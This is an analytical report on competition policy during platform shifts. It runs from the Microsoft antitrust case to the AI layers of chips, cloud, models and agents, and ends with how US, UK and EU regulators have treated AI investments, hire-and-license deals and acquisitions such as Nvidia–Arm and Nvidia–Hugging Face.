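The US government first acted against Microsoft over the fees it charged PC makers, who paid for every PC they sold, whichever operating system was on it. A customer who chose a rival system in effect paid twice. In 1994 Microsoft agreed to stop. In May 1998 the Justice Department and 20 states brought a much larger monopolization case. Netscape's browser and the programming language Java let developers write programs that would run on any computer, which could have made Windows much less important. Microsoft had responded by requiring PC makers to include Internet Explorer and threatening those that shipped Netscape.

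Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft and in June 2000 ordered it to split into an operating-system company and a company for everything else. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but cancelled the break-up. The Justice Department settled in November 2001, and a new judge approved most of the terms a year later. Microsoft could not punish PC makers for installing or promoting rival programs, and it had to publish the technical details those programs needed to work with Windows and accept outside monitoring. The last of these duties expired in 2011.

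People who think the antitrust case against Microsoft mattered, among them Tim Wu, the law professor who wrote *Nascent Competitors* with Hemphill, point to how much Microsoft controlled in the early 2000s. Nearly all PCs ran Windows, and more than nine in ten people browsed the web with Internet Explorer, so most people could reach Google only through Microsoft's software. Microsoft could have made its own search engine hard to avoid or pressed PC makers to keep Google's programs off their machines, much as it had done to Netscape.

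After the antitrust settlement, Microsoft had to be more careful. In 2006 Google paid Dell to install Google's software on new PCs, the kind of deal that Microsoft had once punished. When Google complained in 2007 that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own program for searching a computer's files, Microsoft agreed with antitrust enforcers to change Vista. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the case had distracted him at the critical time, and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Android.

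Manne and Auer, in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, reply that the remedies were weak and that new technology took away Microsoft's control. Microsoft kept Windows, Office and the browser in one company, and Windows still ran on the great majority of PCs. Some supporters of enforcement agree that the remedies were weak, including the economist Carl Shapiro, who titled his article on them "Microsoft: A Remedial Failure". Microsoft's control weakened because people moved to websites and phones, where owning Windows gave it much less of an advantage.

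Manne and Auer also recall the confident predictions of the 1990s. Many people expected MSN to make Microsoft the gateway to the internet, but it never came close. A competitor told *The New York Times* that Microsoft wanted to tax every transaction in the world. Arrow himself told the court in the first case that large-scale software makers had natural advantages that kept others out. He was right about PC operating systems, where no rival has come near Windows, but the advantage did not carry over to phones.

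The timing also supports Manne and Auer. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, Microsoft began moving its internet group under the Windows managers soon after it released the third version of Internet Explorer in 1996. The big lawsuit came in 1998, so it cannot have caused the decision that did most to take Microsoft out of the internet business. When Google complained in 2006 that the new Internet Explorer sent searches to Microsoft by default, the Justice Department took no action because users could easily change the setting. Google kept its lead anyway.

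The case that the lawsuit mattered is weak for phones. Microsoft was free to build phone operating systems, and the two it built failed for commercial reasons. Gates has an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit, although he also called the failure his own mistake. The case is stronger for search. Google was young and depended on Microsoft's browser, Microsoft had recently used its control of PCs against a similar company, and the settlement banned some of the methods it had used. The lawsuit probably did not create Google's opportunity, but it made blocking Google riskier for Microsoft.

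Manne and Auer add that if fear of another lawsuit was enough to restrain Microsoft, it should restrain today's large companies too. This is a fair argument against writing new laws but a poor argument against enforcing existing ones, because companies fear lawsuits only if governments sometimes bring them.

### What to look for

Sidak and Teece, in *Dynamic Competition in Antitrust Law*, recommend that authorities pay less attention to market shares and more to potential competitors and companies' capabilities. The table turns the theories into conditions that officials could check while a platform shift is still under way. Because it draws heavily on the smartphone, its fit with that case is no evidence that it will predict the next one. Some conditions also matter more than others. For Facebook, not controlling the phones mattered less than already having its users' friends on the service.

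| What to check | Incumbent probably gets stronger | Incumbent is more at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on its existing profits | The new technology adds to them | The new technology replaces them, and managers still hope to keep them |
| Its users, data and distribution | They work just as well with the new technology | The new technology needs different ones |
| Newcomers' access to the same things | Only the incumbent or its partners can supply them | Newcomers can rent them or build them quickly |
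| Control of devices and defaults | The incumbent owns them or can pay for exclusive use | A rival owns them and wants to use them itself |
| Promising start-ups | There are few, and the incumbent is free to buy them | There are many, or the strongest refuse to sell |
| Old and new businesses | They can share a brand, a sales force and a strategy | One has to hold back to protect the other |
| Large companies in nearby markets | They stay out, or the incumbent pays them | They gain from attacking, even at a loss |

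## Does AI resemble the smartphone shift?

OpenAI, then a research company that few people outside the field knew, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its products had around a billion users by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks the industry. The smartphone ruined the leaders in handsets and phone operating systems but strengthened the leaders in search and social networking, so AI also needs a separate answer for each layer:

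| Layer | What it supplies | Leaders in late 2026 | How they reach customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia sells to cloud companies and AI developers, while Google and Amazon mostly rent out their own chips |
| Cloud computing | Rented computers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Contracts with businesses that already rent from them |
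| Foundation models | Large general models that other products adapt | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Their own apps, sales to software companies, and the cloud companies |
| Assistants and agents | Chatbots, and software that carries out tasks for a user | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic | Their own apps, plus any phones, browsers, office software or social networks they own |

### Chips and cloud computing

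AI changed the leader in chips. Intel had dominated processors for PCs and servers for decades, but AI models run best on a type of chip that Nvidia originally developed for video games. Nvidia was already an established company, as Apple was when it moved into handsets from computers and music players. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips that Google and Amazon design make up much of the rest.

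Nvidia's main challengers are therefore two large companies that also buy from it. Google owned more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper computing helps everything else Google sells, which is why it can afford to compete with Nvidia and could afford to give Android away. Nvidia's defence is its scale. Its commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and few challengers could commit that much.

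Cloud computing has changed less. Businesses spent $168 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these shares from the analysts at Synergy Research Group:

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
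| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three leaders' share of the market fell from 62% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. Amazon lost share even though its cloud sales grew by 39%, much as RIM once lost share while selling more BlackBerrys, but it lost most of that share to Google, not to a start-up. Among the newer entrants, SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in 2026, has 3% of the market, and Anthropic and the specialist CoreWeave have 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

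Cloud computing looks much like search did in 2008 on the list of conditions. AI adds to the profits Amazon, Microsoft and Google already earn, and their data centres, customers and contracts carry over to it. Ownership of AI computing power is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

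### Foundation models

Start-ups have done far better in foundation models than they did in phones. Only one of the five largest smartphone makers of 2015 was founded after the iPhone's launch. In AI, two of the three leading developers are OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), which gathers figures published up to April 2026, reports that Anthropic had 32% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software, up from about 12% in 2023, while OpenAI had 25% and Google 20%. These shares may well have changed since.

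OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed independent, unlike Instagram and WhatsApp, which sold themselves to Facebook before they had much revenue. By early 2026 OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $25 billion and Anthropic about $30 billion, by Besanson's figures. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record.

This is good evidence that incumbents could not simply claim the new layer, but weaker evidence that they are losing their old ones. Google still handled about 90% of searches worldwide in early 2026. By Besanson's figures, its Gemini app had 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and more than two billion people a month saw the AI summaries above its search results. Its models are also among the best. Google introduced the summaries even though a user who reads one may click on fewer advertisements. This replacement effect should have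 made it hesitate, but it could see that ChatGPT would take the searches anyway.

Microsoft is the best evidence that distribution is not enough to win AI customers. Businesses pay for 450 million Microsoft 365 accounts, and Microsoft could offer its Copilot assistant to all of them. By early 2026 it had sold 15 million Copilot subscriptions, about one for every thirty accounts. Copilot's share of people who pay for an AI service fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's, so customers could get much the same models elsewhere.

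Newcomers can also start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that outside developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone by August 2026. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, although they can rent more abroad. That they got so close with so little computing power of their own suggests that a lead in models is hard to keep. But an incumbent can stop publishing its models. Meta gave away its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights.

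Independent developers still depend on larger firms for computing. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing each developer used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the suppliers.

| Developer | Computing power used | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
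| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.0 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, but they show that Anthropic rents from Google, a direct competitor in models. Several cloud companies also invest in the developers they supply. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a market can offer many models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

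How much this matters depends on whether a developer can go elsewhere. Anthropic has more choice than Google had when it depended on Microsoft's browser. It now also uses Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX built, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there is capacity beyond what they use.

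### When a supplier gains by serving its rivals badly

AI developers sell access to their models to companies that compete with their own products. Anthropic, for example, supplies the models behind Cursor and other programming tools while offering its own programming agent, Claude Code. Besanson's paper shows when such a supplier would gain by giving its rivals slower, less reliable or more limited access.

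In the model, an app's quality depends partly on the access its maker gets and partly on the maker's own work. If the supplier gives rival apps worse access, some of their users will move to the supplier's own app, where it earns a profit on each of them. But some rivals will also close or switch to another supplier, and their fees will stop. The supplier discriminates when

*α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *p* × *ρ* × *η* ÷ *q*

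The left side is the supplier's gain from making its own app better than rivals' apps. *α* is the share of an app's quality that depends on access to the model, *m* is the supplier's profit per user, *S* is its app's market share and *s* is the share of each rival. The right side is the supplier's loss in fees. *p* is the fee that each rival pays, *ρ* is the chance that a rival stays in business with this supplier, *η* measures how sharply that chance falls when access gets worse, and *q* is the quality of access that rivals get.

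As a rough example, suppose ten rival apps each pay the supplier $1 million a year. The supplier slows their access, two of them leave, and its own app gains 150,000 users worth $20 each. It earns $3 million and loses $2 million, so slowing them is profitable. If switching suppliers were easier and four rivals left, it would lose $4 million and do better to treat them fairly.

A supplier may treat everyone equally while it is attracting developers, then let their service get worse once they have built their products around its model. Instagram did something similar when it stopped showing its photos on Twitter.

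A supplier can also keep its strongest model to itself or to a few partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills, to about a dozen partners, including Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release once it had safeguards in place. A supplier gains more from withholding a model when the model's lead is larger and more customers are left out, and competition in older models doesn't reduce that gain. Besanson accepts that restricting a dangerous model may still be good for the public.

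Besanson thinks Google and OpenAI have the strongest reasons to discriminate. About two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT, while about 80% of Anthropic's comes from businesses and software companies, whose fees it would risk losing if it discriminated. Programming tools are the exception, because Claude Code competes with Anthropic's own customers.

The numbers attached to these judgements are unreliable. For Google, the paper assumes *α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4 and 20 rivals, and it defines the gap in access quality as the left side of the formula minus the right. With those inputs the left side cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever Google's market share, yet the paper gives a gap of 0.27. The ranking of companies therefore rests on Besanson's judgement, not on the formula.

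The model also has only one supplier, whereas real app makers can choose among several, and some use software that sends each request to whichever AI model suits it. As of April 2026, nobody had published evidence that Anthropic favoured its own programming tool, although developers complained that spring that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse before its successor appeared. Anthropic denied that it had deliberately moved computing power elsewhere, and Besanson notes that ordinary shortages could produce the same pattern. An authority could test for discrimination by sending identical requests through a company's own app and through the access it sells to others, at the same time of day and over several months.

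### When forcing openness backfires

If dependence on one supplier is the problem, governments could require developers to publish more so that customers can switch suppliers. Xu and colleagues use a formal model to show how that could make things worse.

Their model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, which covers everything from documentation to downloadable weights. An app maker then pays the fee and spends money adapting the developer's AI to its users. In the second period, a rival developer arrives with a low fee, and the app maker either stays or switches.

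Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but also the rival's, because the app maker can reuse published tools and methods. Experience favors the incumbent, since the app maker gets better at working with the incumbent's model the more it uses it, and in the basic version of the analysis none of this know-how carries over to the rival's model. The incumbent keeps its customer only if the advantage from experience is at least as large as the help that its openness gives the rival.

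When experience matters little, the incumbent does best by publishing everything, charging a high fee and letting the customer leave. When experience matters more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less to keep the customer. When experience matters a great deal, it charges a low fee and publishes quite a lot, because heavy use in the first period ties the customer to it in the second.

A rule that requires full openness breaks this last strategy. The incumbent can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee, and it raises the fee instead. The table applies the paper's formulas to the values in its main illustration, with the strength of learning from experience set at 0.26:

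| | Developer chooses | Full openness required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Fee in the first period | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Adaptation work, first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Adaptation work, second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total benefit to companies and users | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The rule raises openness only slightly but multiplies the fee by five, so the app maker does much less with the model in the first period. It can switch to the rival more easily in the second period, but that doesn't make up for the earlier loss.

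The model shows one possible side effect of the rule, and only in a narrow range. With these values, the strength of learning can vary between 0 and about 0.267, and the rule does harm only above roughly 0.257. Below that, it either changes nothing or helps. Xu and colleagues also find that the harm can disappear if some of the app maker's experience carries over to the rival's model. Regulators therefore need to know how much of what a company learns with one model still helps when it moves to another, which nobody has measured well. Current laws in the EU and California require documents and disclosures that fall far short of full openness.

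The same kind of response can undermine subsidies. In some cases, a small payment to app makers for using a model leads the model's developer to raise its fee by more than the payment.

### Could personal agents become the new gateway?

A chatbot answers questions, but a personal agent can also book a table, buy groceries or send an email through accounts its owner has connected. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released such agents for consumers since mid-2026, according to Colville (2026) in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Colville, who writes for the Open Markets Institute, thinks the companies want one agent to replace the dozens of apps and websites people use now. Whoever controlled that agent could charge shops a commission, favour those that pay, and use what it knows about people to set the price each of them sees.

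This would be a more powerful position than Google's in search. A search engine shows a list and the user picks from it, so the FTC could see in 2012 that Google had pushed rival shopping sites off the first page. An agent picks for the user, who may never learn what else was available. In Besanson's model, an assistant favours its owner's services more when those services are more profitable, when users pay less attention and when outsiders find the favouritism harder to detect. Almost by definition, users pay less attention to a task they delegate to an agent, and outsiders find it harder to check the agent's choices.

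Existing platforms have a head start in AI. Colville lists 29 Google products around its Gemini assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, many of which share data with the assistant or steer people towards the company's other services. Meta set up more than 10 million of its Muse agents in about six weeks by offering them to its existing customers. Few start-ups could reach that many people so quickly.

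But people who set up an account may not keep using it. Google+ and Facebook Home also came from companies with enormous audiences, and few people stayed with them. OpenAI has its own agent, Dots, even though it owns no phone operating system, browser monopoly or social network. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) also lists an agent from a start-up, Instinct, among the competitors.

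Colville accepts that the danger is much smaller if people can change agents easily, so the argument depends on how hard it is to switch. Trying a second agent is easy, but moving to one for good may be harder, because an agent gets better as it learns its owner's habits, and people may hesitate to give several companies access to their email and bank cards. An agent also needs permission from the services it works with. If Google gave only its own agent full access to Gmail and Google Calendar, a rival would be less useful to hundreds of millions of people, however good its model was. Agents will probably become an important gateway, but it is too early to say that one company will own it. Officials will learn more about this from the default settings on phones and the terms on which agents can access email and calendars than from the number of accounts.

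### Where the comparison breaks down

**Capital.** Leading AI models require far more capital than smartphone apps did. WhatsApp reached hundreds of millions of people with about 55 employees. By Epoch AI's estimate, one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic cost around $35 billion, and it is no longer the largest. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Such costs favour incumbents and make new model developers dependent on them. They also make a serious challenger easy to spot, since nobody can raise billions of dollars in secret. Authorities will therefore not have to guess which tiny company might become a major model developer, but they may still have to guess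 which of the small companies building products on top of the models will matter.

**Pace.** Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months. Anthropic's share of the business market nearly tripled in about three years, less time than the FTC's case against Meta took to reach trial. A market share measured last spring may already be out of date. Aoki (2026), who works at Japan's competition authority, proposes in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* that officials instead watch indicators such as how easily companies enter and grow, how often the leaders change, and whether customers can switch.

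**Network effects.** Facebook was hard to leave because people's friends were on it. A chatbot is about as useful whether or not a person's friends use it. This helps explain why several developers still share the market and why ChatGPT's early lead did not shut out the others. Aoki sees both network effects and economies of scale at every layer of AI. The claim about network effects seems too strong for chatbots today, but it could become true of agents. If shops and airlines adapt their systems only to the two or three most popular agents, those agents will work better than the rest and attract more users.

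**AI's part in its own development.** AI models already write much of the code and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, whereas the iPhone did not help to design its successors. The tools are also spreading well beyond those companies. According to Besanson's figures, by early 2026 Claude Code was writing about 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

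If AI doubled the speed of a developer's research, a six-month lead would represent twice as much progress. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could then pull ahead of its rivals as no phone maker could. So far the leading models have stayed close, and they may continue to, because the leading developers sell most of their models to anyone, staff move between companies and open-weight developers follow within months. If that changed, an authority that waited eight years to sue, as the FTC did over Instagram, would face a far larger gap than the one it first noticed.

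## How have governments treated AI deals so far?

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, a British chip designer, for $40 billion. Arm licensed its designs to companies that sold chips, including Nvidia and several of Nvidia's competitors. In December 2021 the FTC voted 4–0 to sue to block the purchase, after working closely with authorities in the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea.

This was a vertical merger, one between a supplier and its customer. An independent Arm gains when any chipmaker sells more chips. Suppose Arm earns $5 on each chip that a rival of Nvidia sells, and Nvidia earns $200 on each of its own. If Nvidia owned Arm and gave the rival worse designs, it would lose $5 on every sale the rival lost but gain $200 whenever the customer bought from Nvidia instead. The FTC expected harm in driver-assistance systems for cars, networking equipment for data centres, and processors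 for cloud computing. It also noted that chipmakers shared confidential plans with Arm because Arm did not compete with them.

Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm in February 2022, six months before the trial was due to begin. According to the FTC, it was the first time in many years that companies had dropped a vertical merger after an agency sued. *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021), by the law firm Skadden, warned against reading the suit as a big change in approach, because the vote to sue was unanimous. Arm was also a much easier case than Instagram, since it was an established company with paying customers. The suit is therefore weak evidence that agencies have become better at judging start-ups.

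Blocking the merger probably helped Google compete with Nvidia, but less than the former FTC official who wrote in the Financial Times about Washington's "national champions" suggests. The official argues that because Arm stayed independent, Google could use Arm's designs to build processors and compete with Nvidia in AI chips. But Google had been using its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, and Arm's designs are the basis of the general-purpose processors that work beside them. AI data centres need both kinds, so Arm's independence probably helped mostly with general-purpose processors, which are less contested. Staying independent also doesn't make a supplier neutral. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is abusing its control of processor designs now that it competes in data-centre chips itself.

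### The investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft, Amazon and Google bought stakes in young AI developers instead of buying the companies outright. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the three investors, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, to hand over information about these partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later. The publicly reported sums below come from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025):

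| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| What the developer agreed to spend on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, for the first half of the investment | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore went back to the investor. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the investor's computers, and providing them costs the investor $2.5 billion. The investor has then paid $2.5 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. It also takes less risk than an ordinary investor. One of the cloud companies wrote in an internal document that it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

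The rights the cloud companies received for their investments varied. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and for a time had an observer on its board. The FTC's staff often had to describe such rights without naming the company. At least one partnership gave the cloud company a right to be consulted, and in another, the developer could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud.

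The partnerships also gave cloud companies unusually detailed information about firms that compete with them in AI models. At least one received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. Some could use their partner's models and study how those models had been built, and companies placed engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. Facebook had used Onavo to learn which apps were becoming popular, but the cloud companies could get better information through their contracts.

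The staff thought the partnerships might make computing power and engineers scarcer for other developers, make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers, and help the cloud companies build competing products. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The report came out three days before the change of president in January 2025, and the law firm Troutman called its significance uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

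British officials approached the same deals as possible mergers. The CMA can review a completed deal only if it meets three conditions. The investor must have gained at least "material influence" over the target. The target's UK turnover, then set at more than £70 million, or the firms' combined share of supply must be large enough. And no more than four months can have passed since the deal closed or its main facts came out. None of the four partnerships it examined met all three:

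| Partnership | CMA decision | Why merger law did not apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence, and UK turnover too small |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Influence began in 2019 and had not become control |

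The CMA's decision on Google, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, depended on how little Google could compel Anthropic to do. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Anthropic remained free to buy computing and sell its models elsewhere. The CMA also searched the companies' internal documents for other kinds of influence and found none.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), officials did not think the investment merited an investigation at the time, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. They now believe that Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI that year, and Microsoft agrees, but the deadline for a review has passed.

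The CMA could still have acted if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control. It opened an inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later, possibly with Microsoft's help. Fifteen months later the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept a right of first refusal instead. It remained the exclusive supplier for the service that sells OpenAI's models to other software companies.

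OpenAI looked too young to review in 2019, and by 2023 it was too late to review the original deal. An earlier review would probably have changed little, because in 2019 an official would have had to predict ChatGPT, which is harder than predicting the growth of an app that already had 24 million users. The AI Now Institute criticizes the later investments, arguing that companies use such deadlines, along with non-voting shares and profit rights, to stay just outside the legal definition of a merger.

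The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI in 2024. Its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not gained "control on a lasting basis" but that "the story is not over", according to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*. She then turned to the partnership's exclusivity terms, which fall under the rules on agreements between companies.

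Events since then mostly support the finding that the investors did not control the developers. Anthropic rents computing power from both Amazon and Google, which compete with each other, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. That contract gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft, although the *Financial Times* writer sees it as binding OpenAI to a dominant cloud company. Neither the British nor the European authority found control, though the same writer describes the investors' holdings as "controlling stakes". Official attention may have loosened the ties, since Microsoft gave up its board observer in July 2024 while several authorities were asking questions. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look beyond Microsoft, because it needed more computing power.

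Still, exclusivity and access to a rival's plans can weaken competition even when neither company controls the other. The CMA said its decision on OpenAI was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Deals like this, known as hire-and-license deals, have since become much larger:

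| Deal | Reported price | What moved | What stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders, nearly all staff, a non-exclusive licence | A company that switched to a different business |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, some researchers, a non-exclusive licence | Most of the staff and the product, which the start-up Cognition soon bought |
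| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17–20 billion | The founder, other executives, a technology licence | A company that still operates independently |

American merger notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets. Employees are not assets a company can sell, and a non-exclusive licence normally does not count as a purchase because the owner can keep using the technology. A buyer can therefore hire the people and license the technology that made a start-up a threat without having to notify regulators, whatever it pays.

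British law was more flexible. In its *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Inflection, the CMA reasoned that a group of employees and their know-how can make up a business if they let the business's activity continue elsewhere. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not applied this idea to such a deal before. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was small in the UK.

The European Commission never ruled on Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Vestager had promised in June that such arrangements would not "slip through our merger control rules", according to Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024). Inflection's turnover was too low for an ordinary EU review, so seven countries asked the Commission to take the case. On 3 September the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the cancer-test company GRAIL, that countries cannot refer deals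 they have no power to review themselves. All seven withdrew their requests, as the European Commission (2024) announced two weeks later. The Commission still regarded the deal as a merger, because Inflection was turning to a different activity, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

The AI Now Institute objects that the CMA judged Inflection by its existing share of the market for chatbots and models, the same kind of measure that made Instagram look harmless. The criticism of the method is fair, but the outcome has been less worrying. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion but accepted half that from Microsoft, whose own chatbot has since lost ground. If Microsoft bought Inflection's team to remove a serious rival, it gained little.

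The Groq deal matters more, because Nvidia already leads its market. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models, so it was a nascent competitor in Nvidia's main business. Even $20 billion is only about two and a half weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its November 2026 rate. A leader with that much to protect can afford to pay well for a rival's best people, even if the rival had only a small chance of catching up. The payment does not prove that Nvidia meant to weaken a rival, since it also got technology it could use.

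The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to avoid a merger review, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia promised customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. That question would concern Nvidia's conduct, so the department can pursue it whether or not the deal was a merger.

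### Google's purchase of Wiz and Nvidia's of Hugging Face

Conventional purchases still happen too. The Justice Department cleared Google's purchase of the security company Wiz in late 2025, while still in court with Google over search and advertising technology. The *Financial Times* writer treats the clearance as proof that the administration is not resisting consolidation. But Google was only third in cloud computing, so a better security product could help it challenge the leaders, which Hemphill would probably call punching up.

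The main risk was similar to the one with Arm. Wiz also protects computers that its customers rent from Amazon and Microsoft, so Google could gain by making Wiz work less well on them. Google promised to keep Wiz available on all the main clouds. The risk was weaker than with Arm because customers could buy security software from several other companies, whereas chipmakers would have found it very hard to replace Arm's designs.

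Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, announced on 3 September 2026, is closer to the Arm case. The model-sharing site has more than 3 million models and 18 million developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia would pay Hugging Face's shareholders $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion more to keep the company's staff. Bologa puts the site's annual revenue at $150 million, so the shareholders would receive about 80 times that amount.

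Models on the site run on chips from several manufacturers. If Nvidia owned the site, it could make models easier to find, download and run on its own chips than on a rival's. Reuters' sources say the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia promises to keep the site open to other companies' chips and clouds. By late October there had been no public sign of a second request.

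Instagram cut its photos off from Twitter within months of the OFT's clearance, so a promise of openness deserves some caution. But Nvidia has a reason to keep its promise. It makes most of its money from chips, and open models help it sell more of them because they let more people build their own models instead of using OpenAI's. The greater danger is that Nvidia would gradually make rivals' chips work less well on the site than its own, rather than close the site.

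Hugging Face's turnover is probably too low for an ordinary EU review, as WhatsApp's was. Whether the Commission could examine the deal in another way depends partly on a court case due to be decided on 16 December. In that case, Nvidia is challenging the Commission's review of Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli software company. The Commission reviewed that purchase after Italy used a national power to call in small deals. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face purchase.

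### Washington's two positions

The Trump administration wants American AI companies to grow quickly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". An executive order that month offered government help to groups of companies that sell chips, cloud computing and models abroad as a package. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face inquiry, the Justice Department declined to comment on it but said it would continue to prioritise "advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

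The plan did more than defend the largest companies. It encouraged open models and noted that start-ups often had to sign long contracts with the big cloud companies to get enough computing power. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also kept the Biden administration's merger guidelines, which direct reviewers to consider whether a merger would remove a potential competitor or entrench a dominant firm.

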